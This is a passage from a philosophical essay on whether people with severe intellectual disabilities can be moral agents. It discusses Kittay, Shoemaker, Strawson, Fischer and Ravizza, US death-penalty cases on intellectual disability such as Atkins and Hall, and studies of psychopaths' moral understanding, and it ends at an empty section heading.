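Arpaly's account has more trouble with bad acts. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* describes Mike, an autistic man who wants others to be well but believes that hearing the truth is always good for them. He hurts people with tactless remarks, and when his family explains what went wrong, he finds the explanations far-fetched. Arpaly seems committed to blaming him, since he isn't sensitive to a real moral reason, that the truth can hurt. The paper proposes that people should answer only for reasons one could reasonably expect them to recognise. This is a sensible amendment, and it also applies to praise. Nobody would expect Joan to understand property law, but she may well be able to recognise that Pat is sad.

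### Kindness and behaviour that resembles it

All of this assumes that Joan gave up the scarf because Pat was sad. In a debate with Rowlands on the website IAI, the philosopher Tom Sorell warns against such assumptions. If a five-year-old's scribbles happen to look like a mathematical proof, the child hasn't proved anything. Joan's act may likewise only look like kindness.

Hooley gives a real example from 1996, when a three-year-old boy fell about six metres into the gorilla enclosure at a zoo in Illinois. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, growled at the other gorillas and carried him to the door where the keepers were waiting. The staff had used stuffed toys to train her to look after a baby, so what looked like compassion may only have been her doing what they had taught her.

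Joan's gift also has several possible explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What Joan would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the noise to stop | Leave the room if she can, and ignore silent tears | She gives the scarf to someone who is crying silently, or stays when the door is open |
| Habit | Hand over the scarf whenever anyone cries, even if it doesn't help | She tries something else when the scarf doesn't help |
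| Prompting | Act only when staff are there to nod or point | She does it when she and Pat are alone |
| She wants praise | Look round for a reaction, and stop if none comes | She goes on doing it for months though nobody thanks her |
| Pat's crying upsets her, and she wants comfort for herself | Hold on to the scarf more tightly | She gives it away |

None of these observations would be decisive, because someone who wants praise can also be patient, and someone who dislikes noise may have learned that silent crying often turns into loud crying. But a single alternative would have to explain all of them. If Joan's behavior over several months counted against every alternative in the table, kindness would be the simplest explanation.

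Whether an animal experiment is evidence of a moral motive depends on its details. Rowlands cites a 1959 study by Russell Church in which rats would not press a lever for food if this gave other rats an electric shock. In later experiments by Stanley Wechkin, hungry monkeys refused food if taking it shocked another monkey. One held out for twelve days, so it must have had a strong motive. But a shocked monkey screams, and the hungry monkey may have hated the sound. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to let the monkey stop the sound without stopping the shocks.

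Borchert and Dewey say that when a reason-based explanation and a more mechanical one both fit the evidence, we should prefer the reason-based one. This may be fair in Scarlett's case, because the fire is long over. But Joan still lives in the house, so anyone who wants to know why she gave up the scarf can look for more evidence by continuing to watch her.

The psychologists Marian Sigman and Connie Kasari studied how children responded when an adult playing with them pretended to get hurt. Sigman and colleagues found that children with intellectual disabilities, like children without disabilities, paid close attention to the adult, while autistic children looked at the adult less. In a later study, Kasari and colleagues found that children with Down syndrome offered more comfort than the comparison children did.

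These results don't fit well with the idea that concern for others simply rises with intelligence. They are weaker evidence about Joan, because most people with Down syndrome have milder disabilities than hers. A child who pats an adult's arm may also just be copying what people at home do when someone gets hurt. Experiments in which the child has to give up something to help, such as a favourite toy, would be more informative.

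### Sesha Kittay

The most detailed philosophical description of a person with a disability at least as severe as Joan's is Eva Kittay's account of her daughter Sesha. *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status* (Martinič, 2025) quotes and summarises passages in which Kittay describes Sesha as warm, very responsive, shy with strangers and fond of good-looking men. Sesha has deep relationships with her family and long-standing carers, loves music and is sensitive to other people. Kittay says that Sesha has never acted maliciously or tried to harm anyone. According to a report on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2017), Kittay also thinks that people like Sesha understand more than they can do. Her example was that Sesha had shown she wanted others to see her as a woman.

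Kittay wrote much of this in a dispute with Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer about moral status. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends "moral individualism" and argues that belonging to the human species does not give anyone a higher moral status than an animal. He and Singer think that status depends on an individual's own psychological capacities. *More untimely stuff about disability* (Bérubé, 2008), a literary scholar's account of a conference where both men spoke, describes McMahan's argument. Most people think that it is worse to kill a human being than a squirrel. If the reason is not a soul or something similar, he argued, it must be a difference in mental capacity, and then killing someone with a severe cognitive disability is less wrong than killing someone without one, other things being equal.

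Kittay replies that the human community is more like a family. Sesha's place in it depends on her relationships, and everyone is "some mother's child". McMahan and Singer compare favouring one's own species to racism. Kittay answers that racists claim valuable traits for their own group and use them to exclude others. She therefore thinks that looking for capacities that give people higher status is more like racism than family loyalty is. Bérubé replied at the conference that past attempts to deny some human beings rights had ended in catastrophe, so it is wiser to include everyone. Martinič agrees that people with severe disabilities have full status but objects that Kittay gives no good reason to leave out animals, who also form close bonds.

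None of this settles whether Sesha is a moral agent. If Kittay is right about moral status, Sesha would have it even if she had never done anything kind, because she would still be someone's child. On McMahan's approach, her conduct could matter to her status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ability to respond to moral demands among the attributes that philosophers have thought confer full moral status. If someone showed that Sesha had this ability, McMahan would have a reason to rank her higher.

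Kittay's description contains some evidence about Sesha's agency. The weakest is that Sesha has never tried to harm anyone, since she may be unable to plan to hurt someone or may simply never have wanted to. Joan once hit Pat, which makes her record worse but also shows that she can act against someone. Sesha's sensitivity to other people is better evidence, though it would help to know what she does when she notices that someone is sad.

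Comparing Sesha with a dog offends many people, including Kittay, who says that her daughter's actions are "humanly imperfect, not canine perfect". The encyclopedia reports a disagreement over whether the evidence philosophers use to assess animal minds is equally relevant to human minds. Rowlands's argument can support Joan's case without any such comparison. He argues that acting from a moral motive does not require examining the motive. If he is right, this would be true of human beings even if no animal had ever had a moral motive.

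### Virtue without the use of reason

Some Catholic thinkers say that a person can be virtuous with far less understanding than Joan has. An essay in the Church Life Journal describes the author's older brother Vicente, who is 38 and has the measurable mental level of a five-month-old. He can't talk or walk and, as far as his family can tell, doesn't understand what they say. He likes country music, hates mashed potatoes and smiles when someone teases him by draping a towel over his head.

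The essay follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in holding that brain damage can stop the intellect from working properly but can't damage the soul, to which the intellect belongs. Most people acquire virtues by practice and reasoning, which Vicente cannot do. But on this view God also gives virtues directly at baptism, along with a kind of knowledge, and can move a person's will to act on them. Vicente can therefore be just, brave or temperate. The essay's examples include looking towards a brother he is angry with, going trustingly to an unfamiliar place, and chewing slowly. But he cannot sin to the extent that he lacks the use of reason.

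Arpaly and Rowlands make moral motives less intellectual, but the essay keeps the traditional link between virtue and intellect and holds that brain damage can't harm the intellect itself. So even if the essay is right, Vicente is not an example of virtue without intellect. The essay's view of the intellect resembles the "intact mind" assumption that Amy Lutz criticises, although the essay doesn't claim that Vicente has hidden abilities that a test could find.

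The essay also describes nothing in Vicente's behaviour that would show whether he chews slowly out of temperance or because he is sleepy or finds chewing difficult. People who share the essay's theology have a reason to believe that he is virtuous, but others can't tell whether he is by watching him eat.

### What relatives know

The accounts of Sesha and Vicente both come from close relatives, who can be sincere and still be wrong, like the helpers in facilitated communication. A mother wants her daughter to be kind, and a carer who has given years to someone wants to believe that the affection is mutual. Relatives also get little correction. If a man misreads his talkative friend, the friend will probably tell him, but Joan can't tell her sister that she gave Pat the scarf only because it was itchy.

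But relatives and carers know things that nobody could see in an afternoon. A visitor who saw Joan put a scarf in Pat's lap would not know that the scarf was precious to Joan, and might think she was tidying up. Joan's sister would know that Joan screamed when a nurse once put it in the wash. She would also know how Joan behaves when a noise bothers her, and whether she usually looks round for praise. Most of the observations that would distinguish kindness from habit require this kind of knowledge. A person who is shy with strangers, as Sesha is, may also show a visitor very little.

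Strangers, including experts, also make mistakes. Bérubé recalls that Singer wrote in 1994 that parents cannot expect a child with Down syndrome to appreciate science fiction or learn a foreign language. Bérubé's son Jamie, who has Down syndrome, came to love *Star Wars*, learned to ask for goat's cheese in French, and discussed with his father whether it is right to eat animals. Relatives don't always overestimate, either. Bérubé once wrote that Jamie would never be able to tell early Beatles songs from late ones, but Jamie went on to know more about the Beatles than most of the people at the conference.

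Jamie could prove them both wrong because he can talk. For someone who can't talk, the best check is to turn what relatives know into predictions. Joan's sister might say that Joan gives people the scarf when they are sad but not when they are merely loud, and that she does it for Pat but never for the new night nurse. An observer who hasn't heard these predictions could record for a few months whom Joan approaches and what is happening when she does. If the sister's predictions came true much more often than a stranger's guesses, her affection for Joan could not explain the difference.

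Some relatives already separate what they know from what they hope. Vicente's brother writes that Vicente sometimes seems lost in contemplation, then adds that he is only guessing. This admission makes his account more believable. It would be easy to test whether Vicente knows his family's voices, but not whether he loves God. The claim that Joan gave up her scarf because Pat was sad is much more like the claim about voices.

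## When people with intellectual disabilities can be praised, blamed or punished

If Joan gave up her scarf because Pat was sad, she deserves some credit. It doesn't follow that Pat would be justified in resenting Joan for hitting her, or that a court could punish Joan for it. Blame and punishment seem to require more understanding than kindness does. Some American courts have used IQ tests to decide how much punishment a person can deserve.

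### Resentment and when to suspend it

A man whose hand is trodden on feels the same pain whether the other person was trying to help him or to injure him, but he will resent it only if that person meant to hurt him or didn't care. The philosopher P. F. Strawson built an account of responsibility on this observation in 1962. Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, explains that Strawson called emotions such as resentment, indignation and guilt "reactive attitudes". People demand basic good will from one another and resent those who don't show it. On Strawson's account, a person is responsible if it makes sense to demand this good will from them.

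A person who treads on a man's hand because somebody pushed them has an excuse. The man can't fairly resent the person who was pushed for this, but he could resent them for something else. An exemption covers the person instead of a single act. Strawson exempted children and people with severe mental illness, among others, because he thought they couldn't take part in ordinary adult relationships. He recommended an "objective attitude" towards them, which means thinking about how to manage, treat or train them.

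Shoemaker thinks that very few people are exempt from responsibility in every part of life, and that most exemptions cover only some parts. Teachers used to scold children with dyslexia for being lazy, but stopped when they learned that more effort wouldn't help. They still blame a child with dyslexia who kicks a classmate. Joan may likewise be exempt from demands about money or promises, which she probably doesn't understand, but not from demands about hitting people.

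### Pulling down a coat

Suppose Joan dislikes the new night nurse. Whenever he hangs up his coat, she pulls it down and leaves it on the floor, though she never touches anyone else's. The act is attributable to Joan because it expresses her character or what she cares about, and the nurse can reasonably conclude that she dislikes him. A person is responsible in the further sense of being accountable if others may fittingly hold them to a demand. Joan is accountable to the nurse only if she can understand that he has some claim on her to leave his things alone. If she can't, his anger will seem to her like one more unpleasant thing about him, and he would do better to hang his coat somewhere else than to get angry with her.

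The blow to Pat is harder to judge. Joan probably knows that being hit hurts, and the biscuit suggests that Pat's reaction mattered to her. So she may be partly accountable for the blow, even if not for the coat.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand for an act to be attributable to them. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* requires only that the act express the agent's character. Vehmas (2011), in *Disability and Moral Responsibility*, reports a stricter version from Shoemaker's earlier work, which requires that the person can see how moral or legal norms apply to what they do. The looser version seems better, because a man can be spiteful to his brother for years without ever thinking about norms. It also makes premise 2, that whoever acts for moral reasons is a moral agent, fairly easy to accept, because an act can then reflect well or badly on Joan even when nobody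 is entitled to hold her to account.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that there is only one kind of responsibility, against Shoemaker, who by then distinguished three. For Smith, people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgement of what matters, because others could in principle ask them to justify it. Joan will never be able to give a justification, so Smith's account excludes her if "in principle" requires that ability, but includes her if it requires only that she thinks badly of the nurse.

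### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a more exact test in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They look at the process that led to the act, such as deliberation or habit, and ask what that process would have led to if the person had had different reasons. The process has to be receptive to reasons, meaning that the person would recognise reasons to act otherwise, in a pattern that other people can make sense of. Some of these must be moral reasons. The process must also be reactive, which only requires one possible situation in which the person has a good enough reason to do something else and does it for that reason.

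A man who would skip a football match if the ticket cost £500, but would go if it cost £1,000, fails the first condition because nobody could make sense of his pattern of choices. The second condition is lenient because Fischer and Ravizza think anyone who can act on one good reason has the general ability to act on other good reasons.

To apply the test to Joan, the staff would need to find out what stops her from hitting people, which they could do without her saying anything. Suppose she lets Pat keep the chair when Pat is crying or has a leg in plaster, but hits her if Pat simply got there first. This pattern makes sense, and Pat's distress is a moral reason, so Joan would probably pass. She would fail if she hit whoever was in the chair, whatever state they were in.

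How much intelligence the test requires depends on the reason. It takes very little to notice that someone is in tears. It takes more to see that Pat has as much right to the chair as anyone else, and a good deal more to see why a carer should not borrow from a resident's savings. More intelligent people can therefore be responsible for more kinds of act, but their intelligence doesn't make them more responsible for each one. An accountant and a cleaner who both kick a dog may be equally to blame, although only the accountant could be to blame for a misleading set of accounts. This fits the threshold view if we add that the threshold is higher for some reasons than for others.

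Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own. It becomes their own when they learn to see themselves as someone whose choices make a difference and as a fair target for other people's reactions. Children usually learn this from adults who praise and scold them. Joan may have learned it too, but the biscuit is weak evidence, since she may only have wanted to end an awkward hour.

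### Shoemaker's appeal to empathy

In a 2009 paper, Shoemaker argued that accountability depends more on emotion than on reasoning. As Vehmas quotes him, an accountable person must be able to recognise other people's distress, understand what it is like for them, and feel what they feel. They don't need to be able to apply abstract moral principles. On this view, a clever person without empathy, such as a psychopath, would be less accountable than a kind person with a mild intellectual disability.

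But Shoemaker also argued that people with mild disabilities are accountable mainly to family, friends and carers, because their development has stopped at what Piaget called the stage of concrete operations. Children usually reach this stage at about seven. They can then reason about things they can see or have experienced, but not about abstractions, such as the principle that all members of a moral community owe one another recognition. Suppose Tom, who has a mild disability, works in a café. He feels terrible if he shouts at his sister and she cries. But a customer he shouts at can appeal only to what anyone owes a stranger, and on Shoemaker's view Tom will often be unable to respond to that appeal.

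Vehmas finds this "empirically clearly unfounded". He points out that most people feel more for those close to them, so a preference for one's sister is not a sign of disability. He also objects that Shoemaker takes Piaget's account of normal development for granted, even though social conditions also affect development. People labelled as deviant may come to behave as the label suggests. In the self-advocacy movement, people with intellectual disabilities campaign on their own behalf and stress the humanity they share with other citizens.

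A self-advocate who tells a town council that disabled people are citizens like everyone else has grasped mutual recognition among strangers, an idea Shoemaker thought people with mild intellectual disabilities could not understand. A few such people are enough to refute a claim about everyone with a mild disability, but they don't show what is typical, since people who join a campaign are probably more able and confident than most. The British men in Langdon's studies fell furthest behind on the question about law, which gives some support to Shoemaker's idea that impersonal demands are harder. But someone who has trouble explaining what laws are for may still be moved by a stranger's complaint.

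Vehmas's appeal to social causes is less effective. If years in an institution left a man unable to see why a stranger's complaint matters, he still can't see it, even though the institution is to blame.

Vehmas also argues that tests make people with intellectual disabilities seem less capable than they are. Researchers have long believed that people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to almost any question. According to Vehmas, work by Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki shows that they often do so because interviews leave them little room to say what they think. He adds that, like everyone else, they are more competent and active with people they know well.

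Shoemaker's view would predict this last remark, but he and Vehmas disagree about the cause. Shoemaker thinks that Tom lacks a concept, while Vehmas thinks that he is nervous or that strangers don't give him a chance. To find out who is right, researchers could have a stranger complain to Tom in plain words, in a place he knows, with enough time for him to answer. If he responded to her much as he does to his sister, Vehmas would be right about him. Until someone does this with many people, it seems wrong to assume that a person like Tom can't answer to strangers.

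This dispute is about mild disability, but Joan's is severe. She may well recognise Pat's distress and share some of it. It is less clear that she meets Shoemaker's other requirement, understanding what it is like for Pat. This could mean only that Joan knows how it feels to be hit, or that she can imagine being Pat, who had bad news last week and wanted a comfortable seat. If the first meaning is right, Joan is probably accountable to Pat for the blow.

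### What people lose when others excuse them

Shoemaker argues in his 2022 chapter that people whom others stop holding to account would also lose friendship and love, if Strawson is right that being accountable and being able to have relationships require the same capacities. Exempting Joan if there is any doubt could therefore harm her, even though it may seem kinder.

Shoemaker describes two harms of exempting people from responsibility. They are emotionally starved because others withdraw their feelings from them, and they lose recognition. The philosopher Jonathan Glover interviewed violent patients with antisocial personality disorder at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England, and many described childhoods full of humiliation and disrespect. If being treated as someone who doesn't count helps to cause such disorders, exempting people could make the disorders worse. The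 interviews can't establish this, since the patients had also suffered severe abuse, which may have caused the disorders by itself.

One solution would be to stop exempting people. Shoemaker thinks this works well for autism. Many autistic people value calm, familiar routines and personal space, as many other people do, but show it in less common ways. Others can learn to understand this behaviour and hold autistic people to account like anyone else. The solution works badly for some people with schizophrenia. If a woman tries to kill a man because she believes he is the devil, nobody should thank her for trying to protect people, but blaming her seems unfair.

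Shoemaker therefore rejects Strawson's assumption. To have a relationship with someone, one must be able to imagine oneself in their place, and he thinks people can do this with nearly all human beings, including those with profound intellectual disabilities. Accountability depends on abilities that the person may lack. So Pat can enjoy Joan's company, be sad when Joan is ill and laugh with her at the television, even if Joan is not accountable for anything.

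This solves most of the problem, but not all of it. Shoemaker lists gratitude among the responses to accountable people. If Joan is exempt, Pat can seemingly love her but can't fittingly be grateful for the scarf. This is hard to accept if Joan gave it up for Pat's sake. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that praise and blame have different requirements, because it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't help, while nobody complains of unfair praise. If she is right, Joan can deserve thanks for giving up the scarf even if she couldn't have deserved blame for keeping it.

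It is also unclear whether Joan is exempt on Shoemaker's new account, since accountability now depends on having a deep enough "moral identity". He takes the idea from Glover, for whom it involves caring about what kind of person one is. This sounds like the reflection Frankfurt required of persons, and Joan may be incapable of it. But when Shoemaker discusses autism, valuing peace and familiar things seems to be enough, and Joan values both.

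Other critics object to asking who is exempt. In the draft encyclopedia entry on Biopolitical Philosophy, the philosopher Mich Ciurria complains that even theories that emphasise the social side of responsibility treat disability as a problem or a test case. Tremain (2024), in *When Moral Responsibility Theory Met My Philosophy of Disability*, argues that theories of moral responsibility help to produce the injustice that disabled people suffer and make it seem legitimate. A theory that lists disabled people beside infants and the insane, as examples of who doesn't count, can do harm, but so can refusing to exempt anyone. Pat might then demand that Joan explain herself, and take her silence for defiance.

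In 2021, Melissa de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues published three online experiments in which a total of 1,601 participants read about a fictional defendant who either pleaded guilty or used a defence of mental impairment. Those who read about the impairment defence held the defendant less responsible, blamed him less and wanted less punishment, apparently because they thought he had less moral agency. But they sometimes thought he should have fewer rights after serving his sentence than the defendant who pleaded guilty. People who saw less agency in him also tended to see him as more dangerous.

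The loss of rights didn't appear in every comparison. The participants also judged a stranger from a short description, and all the defendants had committed crimes, so the results may not apply to someone like Joan, whom her housemates know and whose worst act is a slap. Still, the experiments suggest that excusing people can unintentionally reduce their standing.

Carers can respond to harm without resentment or indifference. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has worked with people with personality disorders, recommends "responsibility without blame". Staff tell a patient that he hurt someone and expect him to do better, without being hostile to him. The staff in Joan's home could likewise show her Pat's bruise, keep her from the chair for the evening and encourage her to make it up to Pat. If Joan can learn from this, treating her as fully exempt would deprive her of the chance.

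### Reduced blame in *Atkins v. Virginia*

Criminal courts have to decide how much blame people deserve, and some have tied the answer to intelligence. *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* (Brink, 2013) describes a broadly retributive view, on which blame and punishment are fitting responses to wrongdoing the person is responsible for. On this view, a defendant can argue that the act wasn't wrong, as in self-defence, or that he wasn't responsible for it. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices took a position between full responsibility and none. They held that people with intellectual disabilities may be tried and imprisoned, but that executing them is "cruel and unusual" and so violates the US Constitution.

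Daryl Atkins and an accomplice abducted Eric Nesbitt in 1996, robbed him, made him withdraw more cash and drove him to an isolated spot, where one of them shot him eight times. Each man blamed the other for the shooting, and the jury believed the accomplice. A psychologist measured Atkins's IQ at 59. The prosecution's expert, who gave him no intelligence test, said he was of at least average intelligence.

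The majority accepted that people with intellectual disabilities often know right from wrong. But it said they are less able to process information, learn from mistakes, reason logically, control their impulses and understand other people's reactions, so they are less to blame than other people who commit the same crime. It reasoned that the death penalty is for the worst murderers and even an average murderer doesn't deserve it, so someone less blameworthy than average doesn't either.

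The majority's other reasons have less to do with blame. The threat of execution is unlikely to deter people who act on impulse. Defendants with intellectual disabilities may confess to crimes they didn't commit, can do less to help their lawyers, and may seem to feel no remorse even when they do. These would be reasons for caution even if such defendants were as blameworthy as anyone else. Vehmas's criticism doesn't undermine the point about false confessions, because a police interview is the sort of unequal encounter in which he says people have little room to speak for themselves.

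The argument about blame is weaker than the majority made it sound. Only some of the abilities on its list are part of general intelligence. Impulse control is separate, and understanding other people's reactions is at least partly separate. The majority said that people with intellectual disabilities have these weaknesses "by definition", but the clinical definitions it quoted require limits in only two areas of daily life. Someone with good self-control could qualify because of trouble with schoolwork and holding a job.

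A group's lower average also doesn't show that each member is less to blame. A man with an IQ of 65 who plans a murder for a month may deserve more blame than a man with an IQ of 110 who panics during a burglary. Before 2002, juries could weigh such differences case by case, but the majority doubted that they did it well. It noted that evidence of an intellectual disability could hurt a defendant, because a jury might take it as a sign of future danger. The participants in de Vel-Palumbo's experiments seem to have reasoned similarly. A rule covering everyone with the diagnosis protects people from this mistake, even if it spares some who are as culpable as other murderers.

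An older rule did excuse some people completely. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wants the Supreme Court to overrule *Atkins*, describes it in his dissent in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). English common law forbade punishing people it called "idiots", who could not tell good from evil or understand what the law prohibited. The Court has since compared them to people with severe or profound disabilities and an IQ of around 25. Joan would probably have been among them. But English judges had no IQ tests, and they applied the rule based on what a person understood. The rule also concerned fitness for punishment, and Joan can know enough to be kind even if she knows too little about the law to deserve a prison sentence.

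Thomas also thinks that *Atkins* degrades people with mild disabilities by grouping them with infants and animals as beings who couldn't have known better. This would be a strong objection to a complete exemption, but it doesn't fit *Atkins*. The majority still allowed people with intellectual disabilities to be imprisoned for life for murder, a punishment nobody imposes on infants or animals.

### An IQ of 70, give or take 5

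The majority in *Atkins* let each state decide how to identify intellectual disability. Many chose an IQ of 70 as the cut-off, so a small difference in score could decide whether someone could be executed. But IQ scores are imprecise. Someone who took the test again would probably get a slightly different score, and psychologists estimate the size of such errors using the standard error of measurement. If it is 2.5 points, the range from 5 points (two standard errors) below a score to 5 points above it should contain the true score about 95% of the time.

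| Score on one test | Likely range | Is the bottom of the range 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 63–73 | Yes |
| 74 | 69–79 | Yes |
| 76 | 71–81 | No |

A person who scores 74 could therefore have a true score of 70 or below, though if errors follow a bell curve the chance is only about 5%. Florida courts ignored this possibility and refused to hear other evidence of disability from anyone who scored above 70. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected this rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). A state must allow for the error, and if a defendant's margin of error reaches 70, it must let him show that he has trouble with everyday skills. In practice, this lets people with a single score of up to about 75 make their case. On a bell curve, about 4.8% of people score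 75 or below, compared with 2.3% who score 70 or below.

The score of 74 in the table belonged to Bobby Moore, whom Texas had sentenced to death for a murder during a robbery in 1980. The Texas court decided that his true score was probably in the upper part of the range, because he might have been depressed or not trying when he took the test. It also gave weight to his strengths and his behavior in prison. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court told the Texas court to use the whole range and follow current medical standards. The Texas court ruled against him again, but in 2019 the Supreme Court held that he had an intellectual disability.

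One standard Texas had used came closer to the moral question than an IQ score does. Texas judges had asked, among other things, whether a person could make and carry out plans, and whether he could lie effectively. A man who can do these things probably understands a good deal about what he is doing. The justices objected that such questions invite stereotypes about disabled people. They were right that the questions are a poor way to diagnose a disability, because many people with mild disabilities can plan and lie. But that is also a reason to doubt that the diagnosis reliably shows how much someone is to blame.

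*Hamm v. Smith* concerned Joseph Smith, who with a friend lured Durk Van Dam to an isolated place in Alabama in 1997, robbed him and beat him to death. Smith scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests taken over about 35 years, the first two while he was at school. A federal judge called it a close case, considered evidence about his everyday skills and found that he had an intellectual disability. His lawyers said that at the time of the crime he read at a fourth-grade level and did mathematics at a kindergarten level, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. By the time of the federal hearing, his own expert had found that he could read at an eleventh-grade level.

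The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should treat several scores together, but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without deciding, so the ruling in Smith's favour stands. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that nobody had proposed one correct method of combining the scores and that the lower courts had not examined the question. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that three other justices joined at least in part, thought the lower courts had made a plain statistical mistake.

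Alito has the better argument on the narrow question of Smith's IQ. The five scores average 74.6. Doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one, so a combined score would be a little lower than the average, but still about 72 to 74 if the tests correlate at between 0.8 and 0.9. Errors that might explain one score above 70 are much less likely to explain five, unless all the tests shared a fault, a possibility the justices mentioned in *Hall*.

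Sotomayor argues that doctors give particular weight to everyday skills when IQ scores are close to the cutoff. This makes sense for a diagnosis, whose purpose is to find out what help someone needs. It is less clear why the same diagnosis should decide whether a man deserves to die. Smith's own expert found that he knew right from wrong, and his understanding of the murder would be the same if his IQ were 69 instead of 74.

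Agreement between experts doesn't always save a defendant either. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner, although experts for both sides had concluded that he was ineligible for execution. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that he was now likely to be executed.

These cases give some support to the idea that blame depends on intelligence, because judges and many legislators thought that people with intellectual disabilities are less to blame. But the judges did not try to measure how blame rises with IQ. They treated everyone with the diagnosis alike, whether their IQ was 55 or 70, and did not distinguish between people with IQs of 90 and 130. Their approach resembles a threshold view of blame, in which people below the threshold are less to blame.

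### Equal legal capacity

Article 12 of the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to act on them, for instance by signing a lease. The committee that monitors the convention stated in 2014 that a country may not take this power away because a person has poor decision-making skills, and must instead offer support, such as someone who explains the lease in simple words. The United States signed the convention in 2009, but a 2012 Senate vote to ratify it fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

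In 2009 the UN's human rights office applied the same principle to crime. It called on countries to abolish defences that deny criminal responsibility because of a mental or intellectual disability. Courts would ask what the individual defendant knew and intended, as they would with anyone else. *Atkins* takes the opposite approach by protecting defendants because they have a diagnosis.

The UN's approach has the advantage of looking at the abilities that matter for blame. A defendant with an intellectual disability who didn't realise a push could kill would have a defence, and so would anyone else who didn't realise it. But a court would have to find out what he realised, and the majority in *Atkins* had good reasons to think courts often get this wrong.

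The convention gives legal capacity to every disabled adult regardless of ability, so it is not evidence that Joan is a moral agent. The law also allows companies to own property and sign contracts. Treating Joan as an equal in criminal law could even leave her worse off. If Pat called the police about the blow, a court that asked only whether Joan meant to hit her might well decide that she did, while the old common law would probably have let Joan go.

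## Intelligent people with impaired moral concern

Premise 3 of the argument, that some highly intelligent people have impaired moral agency, rests mainly on the example of psychopaths, who feel little remorse and are often as intelligent as anyone else. For the premise to be true, a highly intelligent psychopath has to be less of a moral agent than other people, not just a worse person. Criminal law sometimes excuses people who understand too little, but it doesn't excuse psychopaths.

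### Psychopathy and IQ

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published the classic description of psychopathy in 1941. Ramirez writes in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility* that Cleckley's patients had ended up in prison or hospital for such things as cheque fraud, bigamy and assault, and that most were not murderers. Cleckley wrote that goodness and evil couldn't move one man, Frank, and that despite his sharp intelligence he couldn't see that they moved other people.

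Assessors now mostly diagnose psychopathy with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. They interview the person, read their files and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse, impulsivity and juvenile delinquency. Ramirez reports that people outside prison usually score 5 or 6 out of 40 and that prisoners average 12 to 18. The cut-off for psychopathy is between 25 and 30, depending on the country. Someone could score 0 for lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and refusing to accept responsibility, and still reach 32. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't prove that a person has no moral concern, although such a combination of scores is unlikely because the traits tend to occur together.

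Later research has not supported Cleckley's view that psychopaths are usually more intelligent than average. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the link between psychopathy checklist scores and intelligence as generally weak. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, only the emotional traits, such as callousness, correlated with intelligence, and the more callous men scored slightly lower on intelligence tests.

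A weak link between psychopathy and intelligence is enough for premise 3, because if psychopaths' IQs were distributed like everyone else's, about one in six would score above 115. The proportion may be lower among psychopaths in prison, partly because more intelligent psychopaths may be harder to catch. But researchers have mostly studied psychopaths of ordinary intelligence, so the evidence better supports the more modest premise that normal intelligence does not guarantee moral agency.

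### Hitting a child and talking in class

The best-known evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality comes from an experiment that James Blair published in 1995, using a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel had developed for children. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. They treat only the rule about talking as a convention.

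Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. They heard short stories in which a child hurt someone, damaged something or broke a school rule, for instance by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was all right, how bad it was and why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The other offenders distinguished harm and damage from rule-breaking, as children do. The psychopaths mostly didn't, and they seldom mentioned the victim when explaining why hitting was wrong.

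Their mistake was unexpected, though. People who think that morality is just a set of rules should say that hitting is fine once the teacher permits it, but the psychopaths said that even talking in class would still be wrong with permission. Blair's explanation was that they wanted to seem reformed. Brink thinks it more natural to conclude that they treated conventions as moral rules. We can't tell from Blair's results which explanation is right.

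A later experiment tried to stop participants from condemning every act to look good. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did as well as the rest overall, and prisoners with higher IQs did better.

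Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that Blair had asked people what they thought was wrong, while Aharoni and his colleagues asked which acts most people would call wrong. An anthropologist can learn what a village condemns without sharing its views. It also helped the prisoners to be told that the split was half and half, and Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers. These are good reasons to doubt that the prisoners were giving their own moral opinions. But they could evidently predict other people's, which is more than Blair's results had suggested.

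### What later studies found

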